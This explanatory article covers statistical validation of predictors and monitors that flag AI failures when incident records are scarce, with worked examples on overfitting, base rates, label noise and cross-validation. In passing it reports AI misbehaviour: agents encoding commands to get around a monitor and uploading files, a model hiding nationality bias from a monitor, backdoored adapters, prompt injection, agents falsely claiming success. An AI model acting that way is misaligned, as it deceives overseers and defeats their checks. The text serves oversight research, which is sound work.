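# Validating predictors of AI model failures when incident records are scarce and heterogeneous

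## Why a predictor trained on few failures looks better than it is

A predictor of AI failure is a program that scores how likely a case is to be, or to become, a failure of an AI system. A case may be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the transcript of an agent's work, a finished model, or a training run in progress. Developers use these predictors to decide which prompts to block, which transcripts a person should read and which runs to stop. They build the predictors from records of cases where a system misbehaved (failure records) and of comparable cases where it did not (ordinary records). Ordinary records are easy to get, but there are often only a few dozen failure records of a given kind, and these tend to come from different systems, tasks and reporting channels.

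Validation estimates how well a predictor will do on cases it has not seen. The simplest check is to run the predictor on the records it was trained on and count its mistakes. This check is roughly accurate with thousands of failures, but with only a few dozen, a predictor that has no ability to predict new failures can look nearly perfect.

### What goes in and what comes out

Someone first has to turn each record into a list of numbers, its features. For text these may be word counts. Where developers have access to the inside of a language model, they can also use its activations, the thousands of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers as it processes a piece of text. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that works on activations. The procedure in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) is typical: take a prompt and the model's response, read off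 the activations at the last token of the response, when the model has already committed to an honest or a deceptive answer, and fit a logistic regression to them. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features of one record, w₁ to wₚ are the weights, and b is a constant. Training means searching for weights that give failure records high scores and ordinary records low ones. In use, an operator picks a threshold, and the predictor flags every case that scores above it.

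Many predictors score prompts or transcripts. Some check for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Others check tool-call logs for signs that an attacker has taken over an agent, or check whether an agent has reported success on a task it failed. One deployed model can produce millions of transcripts, so only the failures are scarce.

Other predictors score whole models or training runs. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tries to recognise poisoned adapters, small sets of add-on weights that carry a hidden trigger, from the weights alone. Its detector had 100 poisoned adapters for calibration and 50 for testing. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) counts a training run as failed if it finishes below a usable accuracy, and records numerical divergence separately.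 Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of real training runs, together with their settings and code, and found that no method reliably flagged a failing run in advance. Each record requires an entire model or run, so both failures and non-failures are scarce.

### An invented example

This section uses an invented example in which a safety team has collected 48 transcripts of AI agents misbehaving. The transcripts come from six sources, where a source is the dataset, incident, organisation, model or reporting channel that supplied a group of records. The sources contributed 20, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 failures. For each failure, the team adds an ordinary transcript from the same source, so that a predictor cannot score well merely by recognising where a transcript came from. This brings the total to 96 records. A language model processes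 each transcript, and the predictor uses 1,000 of the model's activations as features.

These proportions are plausible. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, used almost the same ones in a simulation of how error estimates go wrong, with 90 records and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the outcome.

Suppose the team's predictor, at a chosen threshold, flags 36 of the 48 failures and 6 of the 48 ordinary transcripts. The true-positive rate is the share of failures flagged, here 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary transcripts flagged, here 12.5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

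The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript. The team can compute it by hand by pairing each of the 48 failures with each of the 48 ordinary transcripts, which gives 2,304 pairs, and counting the pairs in which the failure scores higher, with ties counting as half. If the count is 1,843, the AUC is 1,843 / 2,304, or 0.80. A predictor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. Medical statisticians call the same quantity the c statistic.

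The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the predictor does badly at the strict thresholds operators need. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%.

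### How a classifier fits by accident

Suppose the team now relabels each of the 96 transcripts "failure" or "ordinary" by tossing a coin. The features then have no relationship to the labels, so no predictor can do better than chance on new transcripts. Training still produces a predictor that matches all 96 labels.

Requiring a linear classifier to score every record labeled "failure" exactly +1 and every other record exactly −1 gives a system of 96 linear equations, one per record, in 1,000 unknown weights. The system has a solution for every possible set of labels, provided that no transcript's features are a weighted sum of the features of the others. The resulting classifier makes no mistakes on the 96 records, and its AUC on them is 1.0. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) treats as trivial the case of fewer records than features,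 where a linear boundary can always separate the classes.

Even if the team cut its 1,000 features to fewer than its 96 records, a linear predictor could still separate the records perfectly when their labels are random. In the 1960s the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate his result for large datasets. They say that when labels are coin tosses, separation is almost certain if the number of features exceeds half the number of records, and almost impossible below that. Cover's counting formula also gives exact values for small datasets. For N records and d adjustable weights, the share of labellings that a linear boundary can separate equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 96 records, a boundary with 36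 weights can separate fewer than 1% of labellings, one with 48 weights can separate exactly half, and one with 60 weights can separate more than 99%.

When labels are imbalanced, a logistic regression needs fewer features to separate the training records perfectly. If nine records in ten carry the same label, the boundary above which Candès and Sur calculate that this usually happens falls from 0.5 features per record to about 0.255. A team with 96 records, ten of them failures, would reach that boundary at roughly 25 features.

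With real labels, a predictor may separate the records perfectly because the features carry a signal, but a large number of features can produce the same result. Perfect separation therefore doesn't show whether there is a signal. It is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on probing methods, tested 28 layers of activations on each of six datasets in a setting with few training examples, and found that a linear classifier could reach zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases.

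### Overfitting and optimism

Statisticians call this overfitting. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical research, defines it as the tendency of models to capture some of the random variation that any dataset contains. Apparent performance is a predictor's score on the records it was trained on, and optimism is apparent performance minus performance on new records. In the coin-toss experiment, the apparent AUC is 1.0 and the AUC on new transcripts is 0.5, so the optimism is 0.5, the maximum for a predictor that does no better than chance on new records.

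Optimism is usually smaller than that, but it can occur with far fewer than 1,000 features. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with data on 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. The model was a logistic regression with 14 features, four of them clinical and ten pure noise. Fitted to all the patients, it reached an AUC of 0.815. The researchers then drew 500 smaller samples at each of several sizes, starting at 200 patients, or about 31 deaths at that death rate. In small samples, the apparent AUC was much too high on average and ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Both the optimism and the spread shrank as the samples grew, and in very large samples the optimism was negligible. Apparent performance on few failures is therefore too high on average, but it varies so much that a team can also see a figure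 below the true one.

The invented team has 48 events, or about one for every 21 variables, which is far below a rule of thumb from medicine. *Anterior surgical treatment for cervical degenerative radiculopathy*, a study that predicts which neck operations will not succeed, follows the statistician Ewout Steyerberg in recommending at least 100 events and at least ten events per variable, preferably 20. The study also acknowledges that there is no consensus on such numbers.

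Developers usually add a penalty that pulls the classifier's weights towards zero, so that it cannot rely heavily on hundreds of features at once. This reduces optimism, often by a lot, but does not remove it, and the strength of the penalty can itself be overfitted to the records. Adding more records is a more reliable remedy. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether a language model's activations carry information about its coming choices, trained its original probe on activations with 5,376 dimensions and 2,625 training cases. It reports that later probes could also overfit substantially. The score on one control task was 0.394 with about 218 training cases, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852.

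Besides chance patterns, a predictor can learn patterns that are real in its training records but absent elsewhere. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, found that some detectors with high scores on held-out data classified harmless text as an attack with near certainty when it contained security vocabulary. The paper suggests, without testing this directly, that such words appear alongside attacks in the training data. Collecting more records from the same sources would not fix this, because they would contain the same pattern.

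### Why rare failures spoil a good score

Suppose the team has removed all optimism from its estimates and knows that its predictor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It applies the predictor to a million transcripts, of which 100 are failures. The predictor catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary transcripts, producing 9,999 false alarms. Someone who reads all 10,089 flagged transcripts will find a failure in about one of every 112.

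The share of all cases in use that are failures is the base rate, here 0.01%. The share of flagged cases that are failures is the precision, here about 0.9%. Writing π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, precision is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same predictor has a very different precision at other base rates:

| Base rate | Failures in a million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
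|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The first row shows the team's own collection, in which half the records are failures. The predictor is the same in every row, and so is its AUC, which depends only on how failures score relative to ordinary records.

Base rates near the bottom of the table are realistic for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI uses a monitor on its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, the company said that about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert in five months and tens of millions of transcripts, or fewer than one in 10,000. The company also said that many of these alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity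 level. The alert rate excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed, so the base rate is unknown.

Published tests tend to contain a high share of failures, which raises precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test records. None of them varied that share. In the paper's own experiments, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same problem. It reports precision of 97% to 99% on a set of transcripts in which 87% were failures. For a detector that catches 63.2% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%, the paper calculates that precision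 would be 25% if 5% of cases were failures, and 6% if 1% were.

The formula holds only if the ordinary cases in use resemble the ordinary records in the test, but the cases in use may be harder. Abbasi and colleagues raised their detector's precision from 3.9% to 11.7%, with the attack rate held at 2%, just by changing how many harmless transcripts looked suspicious.

A predictor with low precision can still be useful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector of agents that wrongly claim success. If reviewers read the 10% of transcripts with the highest scores, they find 72% of the false claims, and half of what they read is a false alarm. That may be acceptable when a person reviews the transcripts, but probably not when a system shuts agents down automatically. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that more false alarms can be justified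 when an alarm prompts a telephone call to confirm a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

A small collection cannot show that the false-positive rate is low enough. For half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.01%, the team's predictor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Even if it flagged none of the team's 48 ordinary transcripts in a fair test, the true rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. The team can get a tighter bound by testing more ordinary transcripts, which are plentiful.

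### Three questions for validation

The word "validation" can be confusing because machine-learning writers often call the data on which they tune a predictor's settings the "validation set", and measure the result on a separate "test set". In *Inconsistency in the Use of the Term "Validation"*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) examined 201 papers on deep learning for medical images and found that 118 used the word only for tuning and 74 only for testing. Here it always means measuring performance on records that did not shape the predictor. A good score on tuning data does not count as validation, because the developer picked the settings that made the score good.

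Medical statisticians further distinguish internal validation, which reuses the population that supplied the training records, from external validation, which uses new cases from another time or place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* ties the internal kind to overfitting and the external kind to whether a model carries over to new settings. The methods divide along that line:

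- Cross-validation trains on part of the records and tests on the rest, in rotation. It asks how well predictors built in this way do on unseen records from the same collection, and with 100 records the answer can easily be ten percentage points off, as Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, showed for brain imaging.
- The bootstrap repeats the whole training on random redraws of the same records. It asks how much of the apparent performance is optimism, so that the team can subtract it.
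- Independent records are ones that somebody collected separately and that nobody consulted while building the predictor. They answer whether this particular predictor, with its weights and threshold fixed, still works on cases from elsewhere.

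## Where failure records come from and how far their labels can be trusted

Validation compares a predictor's scores with the labels on its records. If many labels are wrong, or if the records cover only the failures that someone noticed, even a well-designed validation gives a misleading result. Failure records come from four main sources: public incident databases, developers' monitoring of their own systems, ordinary users' sessions, and tests in which researchers deliberately make a model fail.

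### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Each event is an incident, and editors attach to it all the reports about it, which are usually news articles. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, nearly five per incident. In one incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. One report's headline mentions 54 workers treated, and another's mentions 24 workers sent to hospital.

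If two articles describe the same failure, a team that treats them as separate records counts that failure twice. If one article is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the predictor is also tested on an event it was trained on, which can inflate its score.

Using incidents as the unit avoids this, but incidents vary widely in size. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the database for incidents in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the 12 incidents represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

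The databases are also a skewed sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial events, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the AI Incident Database, almost all through articles in English. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), large companies from the English-speaking world are over-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. People classify the entries by hand, using different definitions, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) identifies some entries that may not be AI incidents.

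A team that wants to score transcripts usually won't find the full prompts or tool calls in a news article, and will never find the model's activations. The database also contains no records of ordinary operation, and if the team takes them from elsewhere, a predictor could do well just by recognising the source of each record. New reporting laws may not help. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

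### Monitoring by developers and transcripts from users

Developers can see much more. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored about 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its own staff use. Each record is a whole conversation, including what the agent read, its written reasoning and the commands it ran. A language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) checks each one for misbehaviour, and the company sends the more severe cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get around monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet.

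Such records contain everything a predictor needs, and ordinary records from the same agents are abundant. However, outsiders normally cannot get them, and the first label comes from another model, the monitor. A team that trains a predictor on the monitor's flags without human review trains it to imitate the monitor. If the team also tests the predictor on those flags, the predictor scores higher when it repeats the monitor's mistakes.

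Outsiders can collect transcripts that users choose to post. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend. The search terms combined names of AI systems with words for deception or shock, and returned 3,391,950 posts with an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and a stronger one then scored each remaining post on a nine-point scale. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

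Of those 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing score, given when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post is not fully credible. Raising the threshold by one point would leave 182 incidents. When two experts scored 52 of the posts, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Finding failures in 20,574 coding sessions

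Complete logs of user sessions can include failures that nobody posted about. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 software repositories whose developers had made the logs public. Each failure record is an episode within a session in which the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant. An episode counts only if the developer objects or corrects the agent in the conversation.

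GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. For each episode it wrote a description, gave a confidence score and copied out quotations with their turn numbers. The instructions told it to leave out doubtful cases. The researchers nevertheless found two recurring kinds of false positive when they inspected 100 of the records:

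- The model criticised an agent for behaviour that the developer had not objected to, such as making a change without asking first.
- The model blamed an agent for something the log could not establish, such as failing to carry out a task when the work may have happened outside the recorded conversation.

The researchers therefore added a second pass, in which GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each claim. It kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes, or 54%. The results depend heavily on the prompt. Removing the descriptions of known errors raised the pass rate from 56% to 74% in their test, and the researchers judged 27 of the 30 newly accepted episodes they read to be false positives.

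Two annotators then reviewed 200 randomly chosen episodes that had survived the second pass and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). To check recall (the true-positive rate), annotators read 30 sessions and scored each one 2 if the model had found every valid episode, 1 if it had found some and 0 if it had found none. The average was 1.77, which can't be converted into a percentage of episodes found. The rating also covers only failures that are visible in the conversation. If a developer repairs bad code without mentioning it, the log doesn't show the failure, so the sessions without episodes, which a team might use as ordinary records, contain an unknown number of failures.

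The episodes are not independent. If one session in a repository contained an episode, the next session there contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. The 16,118 episodes therefore provide less information than the same number of independent failures would.

The labels are also more reliable for identifying failures than for explaining them. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the form of the failure in 79% of cases and on its cause in 65%. Across the whole dataset, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause of failure in 27% of episodes.

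### When the label depends on intent

Researchers who cannot find enough failures can produce them, for example by placing a model in a scenario designed to elicit lies or by training a model to misbehave. Each record is then a transcript from the scenario or, in the second case, a whole model. The supply is practically unlimited, and removing the part of the scenario that elicits lies gives a closely matched ordinary record. The label comes from the test design, in which the experimenter decides in advance which outputs will count as failures.

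Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such designs have not yet produced examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and a transcript may not establish either.

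One difficulty is telling a strategy from a conditioned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. An observer can distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, for instance by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

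Similar doubts arise about language models. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this or just acquired a habit. To find out, the researchers would have to test it under altered conditions.

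Roleplay also makes labelling harder. MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and racing adrenaline. MASK's rules count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All but one rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though the researchers acknowledge that the question itself may make a model suspicious.

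A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade otherwise. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and with the MASK characters, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked. The researchers conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, although a labeller would naturally mark it as a lie.

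Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and see some value in each. One is to label statements that the model itself believes are false, without judging its motives. Any model that deceives must be able to make such statements, and they are easier to elicit than strategic deception. A team would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether to count statements made while playing a character.

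Labels could also come from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues, citing other researchers, add that 2025 models struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning. But any deception the model doesn't write out gets labeled "honest", so a detector that responds only to deceptive wording could get a perfect score.

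Researchers could also train a model on invented documents until it holds a chosen belief. They would then know what the model believes and could see when it says otherwise. This sometimes works, but the model may not adopt the belief, especially if it is implausible. To check, the researchers have to question the model, which brings back the uncertainty they wanted to avoid.

Agents working on realistic tasks provide better evidence in one respect, because their actions may contradict what they say. But realistic behaviour has many possible explanations, and much of it may be reflex. A team could also train a detector on simple deception and hope that it works on strategic deception. Machine learning has examples of such generalisation, and Smith and colleagues do not predict that it will fail here. They argue that nobody can tell whether it has succeeded without trustworthy examples of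 strategic deception to test on.

This argument is strong for labels about intent but much weaker for labels about conduct. Annotators with a complete log can usually agree on whether an agent deleted a file after its user told it not to. A team can therefore get more reliable labels by defining failures by what the system did. Its predictor then won't distinguish deliberate scheming from a bad habit, but that may not matter if the operator would want to stop both.

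### Failures that nobody recorded

In March 2026 OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction employees had independently reported, along with others they had not reported. This is useful evidence that the monitor catches the kind of misbehaviour employees notice, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches all failures, because employees report only the cases they see and consider worth reporting.

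Suppose a company's agents commit 240 failures, of which 40 are conspicuous, such as deleting a colleague's files, and 200 are quiet, such as skipping a test and claiming that it passed. The monitor catches all 40 conspicuous failures and 20 quiet ones. Employees report 20 failures, all conspicuous. The monitor therefore catches 100% of the failures that employees reported, but 25% of all failures (60 of 240).

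If two channels record failures separately, the overlap between them can give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they cannot observe all at once. Let n₁ be the number of failures on one list, n₂ the number on the other, and m the number on both. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's failures as it does of all failures, so m / n₂ = n₁ / N. Rearranging gives the estimated total:

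N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If a monitor flags 60 failures, employees report 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 30 / 20 = 90 failures. The two lists contain 70 different failures, so about 20 are on neither.

The estimate fails when both channels tend to notice the same cases. Take the 240 failures again, but with a monitor that misses a few conspicuous ones and employees who report a few quiet ones:

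| Kind of failure | True total | Monitor (n₁) | Employees (n₂) | Both (m) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| Quiet | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| All together | 240 | 56 | 30 | 19 | 88 |

Within each kind of failure, the two channels are independent and the formula gives the right answer. When the team pools the two kinds, it gets 56 × 30 / 19, or about 88, just over a third of the true total. The overlap is large because both channels find conspicuous failures easily, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered.

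Separating the two kinds corrects the estimate here only because the example assumes that the team knows which failures are quiet. Even then, the estimate of 200 depends on a single shared case. With two shared cases it would be 100, and with none it would be undefined. The estimate will also be too high if the team fails to notice that two records describe the same failure, because m will be too low.

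When the monitor has flagged everything that employees reported, m equals n₂ and the formula reduces to N = n₁. This implies that the monitor has missed nothing, however many quiet failures there are. Reviewers can check more directly by reading a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag. This needs no assumption about independence, but it takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, reviewers will have to read about 10,000 to find one.

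### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose the team from the invented example, with its 48 failure records and 48 ordinary records, has a perfect predictor that flags every true failure and nothing else, but six records in each group have the wrong label. The predictor flags only 42 of the 48 records labelled as failures, because the other six are ordinary. It also flags the six failures mislabelled as ordinary. Its measured true-positive and false-positive rates are therefore 87.5% and 12.5%, although it has made no mistakes.

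The AUC falls as well. If a is the share of failure labels that are wrong and b the share of ordinary labels that are wrong, a perfect predictor has on average

measured AUC = 1 − (a + b) / 2

provided that the labelling errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores. In the example, a and b are both 0.125, so the measured AUC is 0.875. For the episodes of Tang and colleagues, human reviewers put a at about 0.07. If every ordinary label were correct, a perfect predictor would reach 0.965. Since developers repair some failures without comment, b is probably above zero and the ceiling is lower.

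When failures are rare, a few missed ones can badly distort a predictor's measured precision. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 150 failures and the labellers find only 100 of them. About 0.5% of the transcripts labelled ordinary are then failures. A perfect predictor would flag all 150 failures, but 50 of those flags would be counted as false alarms, so its measured precision would be 67%.

These calculations assume that the errors are random. If a language model wrote the labels, its errors probably follow a pattern, such as marking an agent's unusual style as a failure. A predictor can learn that pattern and score higher by repeating the labeller's mistakes. If about one label in eight is wrong and a predictor still has an AUC of 0.95 against those labels, the team should suspect this problem. The team can check by asking people to relabel a random sample of records without showing them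 the original labels or the predictor's scores.

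## Cross-validation: what it estimates and how far it can be off

A team with only 48 failures has few to spare for a separate test set. If it held back a quarter of its records, it would train on 36 failures and test on 12. Cross-validation uses every record for both training and testing, but never for both in the same round.

### The procedure on 96 records

The team from the invented example could proceed as follows:

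1. Shuffle the 96 records and divide them into K = 8 equal parts, called folds, of 12 records each.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a predictor on the other 84 records.
3. Apply this predictor to the 12 records in the first fold and note which ones it gets wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other seven folds, starting the training from scratch each time.
5. Average the errors over all 96 records.

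Write eᵢ = 1 if the predictor that trained without record i gets that record wrong, and eᵢ = 0 if it gets it right. For n records, the estimated error is

estimated error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the eight predictors make 24 mistakes between them, the estimated error is 24 / 96, or 25%, and the estimated accuracy is 75%.

In the coin-toss experiment, each of the eight predictors would still match all 84 of its training labels but only about half of its 12 held-out labels, so cross-validation would show that the training accuracy is too optimistic.

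The team normally discards the eight predictors and trains a final one on all 96 records. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, note that using the cross-validation score for the final predictor assumes that the extra training records make no difference. The extra records usually help a little, so the score tends to make the final predictor look slightly worse than it is. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 records, the true error averaged 41.3% and ten-fold cross-validation gave 41.8%. In another, with correlated features, the figures were 25.6% and 27.5%.

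### Leave-one-out, stratified and repeated versions

If K equals the number of records, each fold contains one record, and the method is called leave-one-out. It trains on 95 of the team's 96 records each time, so its estimates are the least pessimistic, and there is only one way to divide the records.

In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive a formula for the variance of cross-validation estimates. They show that, for scores averaged over records, the number of folds does not affect the leading term of the variance in large datasets. Under ordinary conditions, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold version. Leave-one-out estimates are often said to vary a lot from one dataset to another because the training sets overlap almost completely, but O'Connell and Speiser call this misleading. Small datasets may behave differently. In simulations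 with 100 records, Varoquaux found that leave-one-out was off by about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 8 for an average over 50 random splits.

Leave-one-out can also give an estimate far below the true accuracy, as it does for a predictor that always guesses the more common label in its training data. When the team leaves out a failure, 47 failures and 48 ordinary records remain, so the predictor guesses "ordinary" and is wrong. It is also wrong on every ordinary record, because leaving one out makes failures the more common label. Its estimated accuracy is 0%, although it would get half of new cases right if they were evenly split between failures and ordinary records.

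*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes how, in general, removing a record shifts the average label of the training data away from that record's label. A real predictor is affected less than the one in the example, but its constant term b can still move with the balance of labels. According to the paper, the effect also favours models with weaker penalties when developers use leave-one-out to choose settings.

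Stratified cross-validation avoids this by giving every fold the same mix of labels. Each of the team's eight folds would contain six failures and six ordinary records, leaving 42 of each for training. Stratification matters even more when failures are a small minority, because a random division may leave some folds with no failures.

In repeated cross-validation, the team shuffles the records again, runs the whole procedure on the new folds and averages the results. O'Connell and Speiser show what this can achieve. With R repetitions,

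variance of the estimate = sampling variance + (split noise of one run) / R

Split noise comes from the random division into folds, and sampling variance comes from having these 96 records rather than another 96. Repeating the cross-validation reduces only the split noise. Beleites and colleagues give an extreme case in which the predictors are so stable that every repetition returns the same score. That score is still uncertain because it rests on a small number of test records.

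### AUC when a fold holds few failures

An error rate is an average over records, so the team can add up the mistakes from all the folds. But the AUC compares pairs of records, and records in different folds have scores from different predictors. The team can handle this in two ways.

One option is to pool all 96 scores and compute a single AUC from the 2,304 pairs. This uses every pair, but it assumes that the eight predictors score on the same scale. Suppose there are two folds of equal size. The first predictor gives every failure 0.6 and every ordinary record 0.4, and the second gives every failure 0.9 and every ordinary record 0.7. Each predictor ranks its own fold perfectly. But in the pooled scores, failures from the first fold (0.6) rank below ordinary records from the second (0.7), so the pooled AUC is 0.75 instead of 1.

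The team can instead compute an AUC within each fold and average the eight values. This compares only scores from the same predictor, but each fold has just 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, so the eight folds together use 288, one-eighth of the total. O'Connell and Speiser show that averaging within-fold AUCs adds split noise, which grows with the number of folds, so their favourable result for leave-one-out does not apply to the AUC.

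With very few failures, the averaged AUC can become meaningless. In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) reanalysed a large comparison of models that predict the activity of drug compounds. In one dataset, the three test folds had 35, 30 and 35 compounds, of which only 3, 1 and 6 belonged to the rarer class. One model's AUC on the three folds was 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68. The 0.97 depended on where the model ranked a single compound, and the researchers could not calculate a confidence interval for it in the usual way.

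Researchers disagree about how much the choice between pooling and averaging matters. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can bias the AUC badly downwards, especially with leave-one-out, and that averaging gives highly variable results on small datasets. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reports that the two methods performed similarly in preliminary experiments. Pooling remains in use. The medical imaging software documented in the *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026) combines the predictions from ten folds into one curve.

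Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids both problems but requires training many predictors. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* describes the steps: leave out one failure and one ordinary record, train on the rest, and check whether the resulting predictor gives the failure the higher score. The team repeats this for every possible pair, and the share ranked correctly is the AUC. Both scores in a pair come from the same predictor, and every pair is included. The team would have to train 2,304 predictors on 94 records each. That is easy for a linear probe once the activations are stored, but probably impractical if each predictor is a fine-tuned language model. In that case, a reasonable compromise is to use stratified folds with several failures in each, calculate the AUC within each fold, average the results, and repeat the process many times.

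### Which error cross-validation estimates

The team wants to know how often its final predictor will be wrong on new cases. Cross-validation estimates this less well than it estimates the average error rate of predictors trained in the same way on many datasets of this size from the same population.

A particular predictor may be better or worse than that average, because its training records happened to be more or less helpful. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation score does not reflect this difference. Once the features of the records are fixed, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error.

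This is because linear regression splits the noise in its training data into two independent parts. One part changes the fitted weights, and the other remains in the residuals, the gaps between the recorded outcomes and the fitted line. The model's error on new cases depends only on the first part, because the model uses the weights, not the residuals, to predict them.

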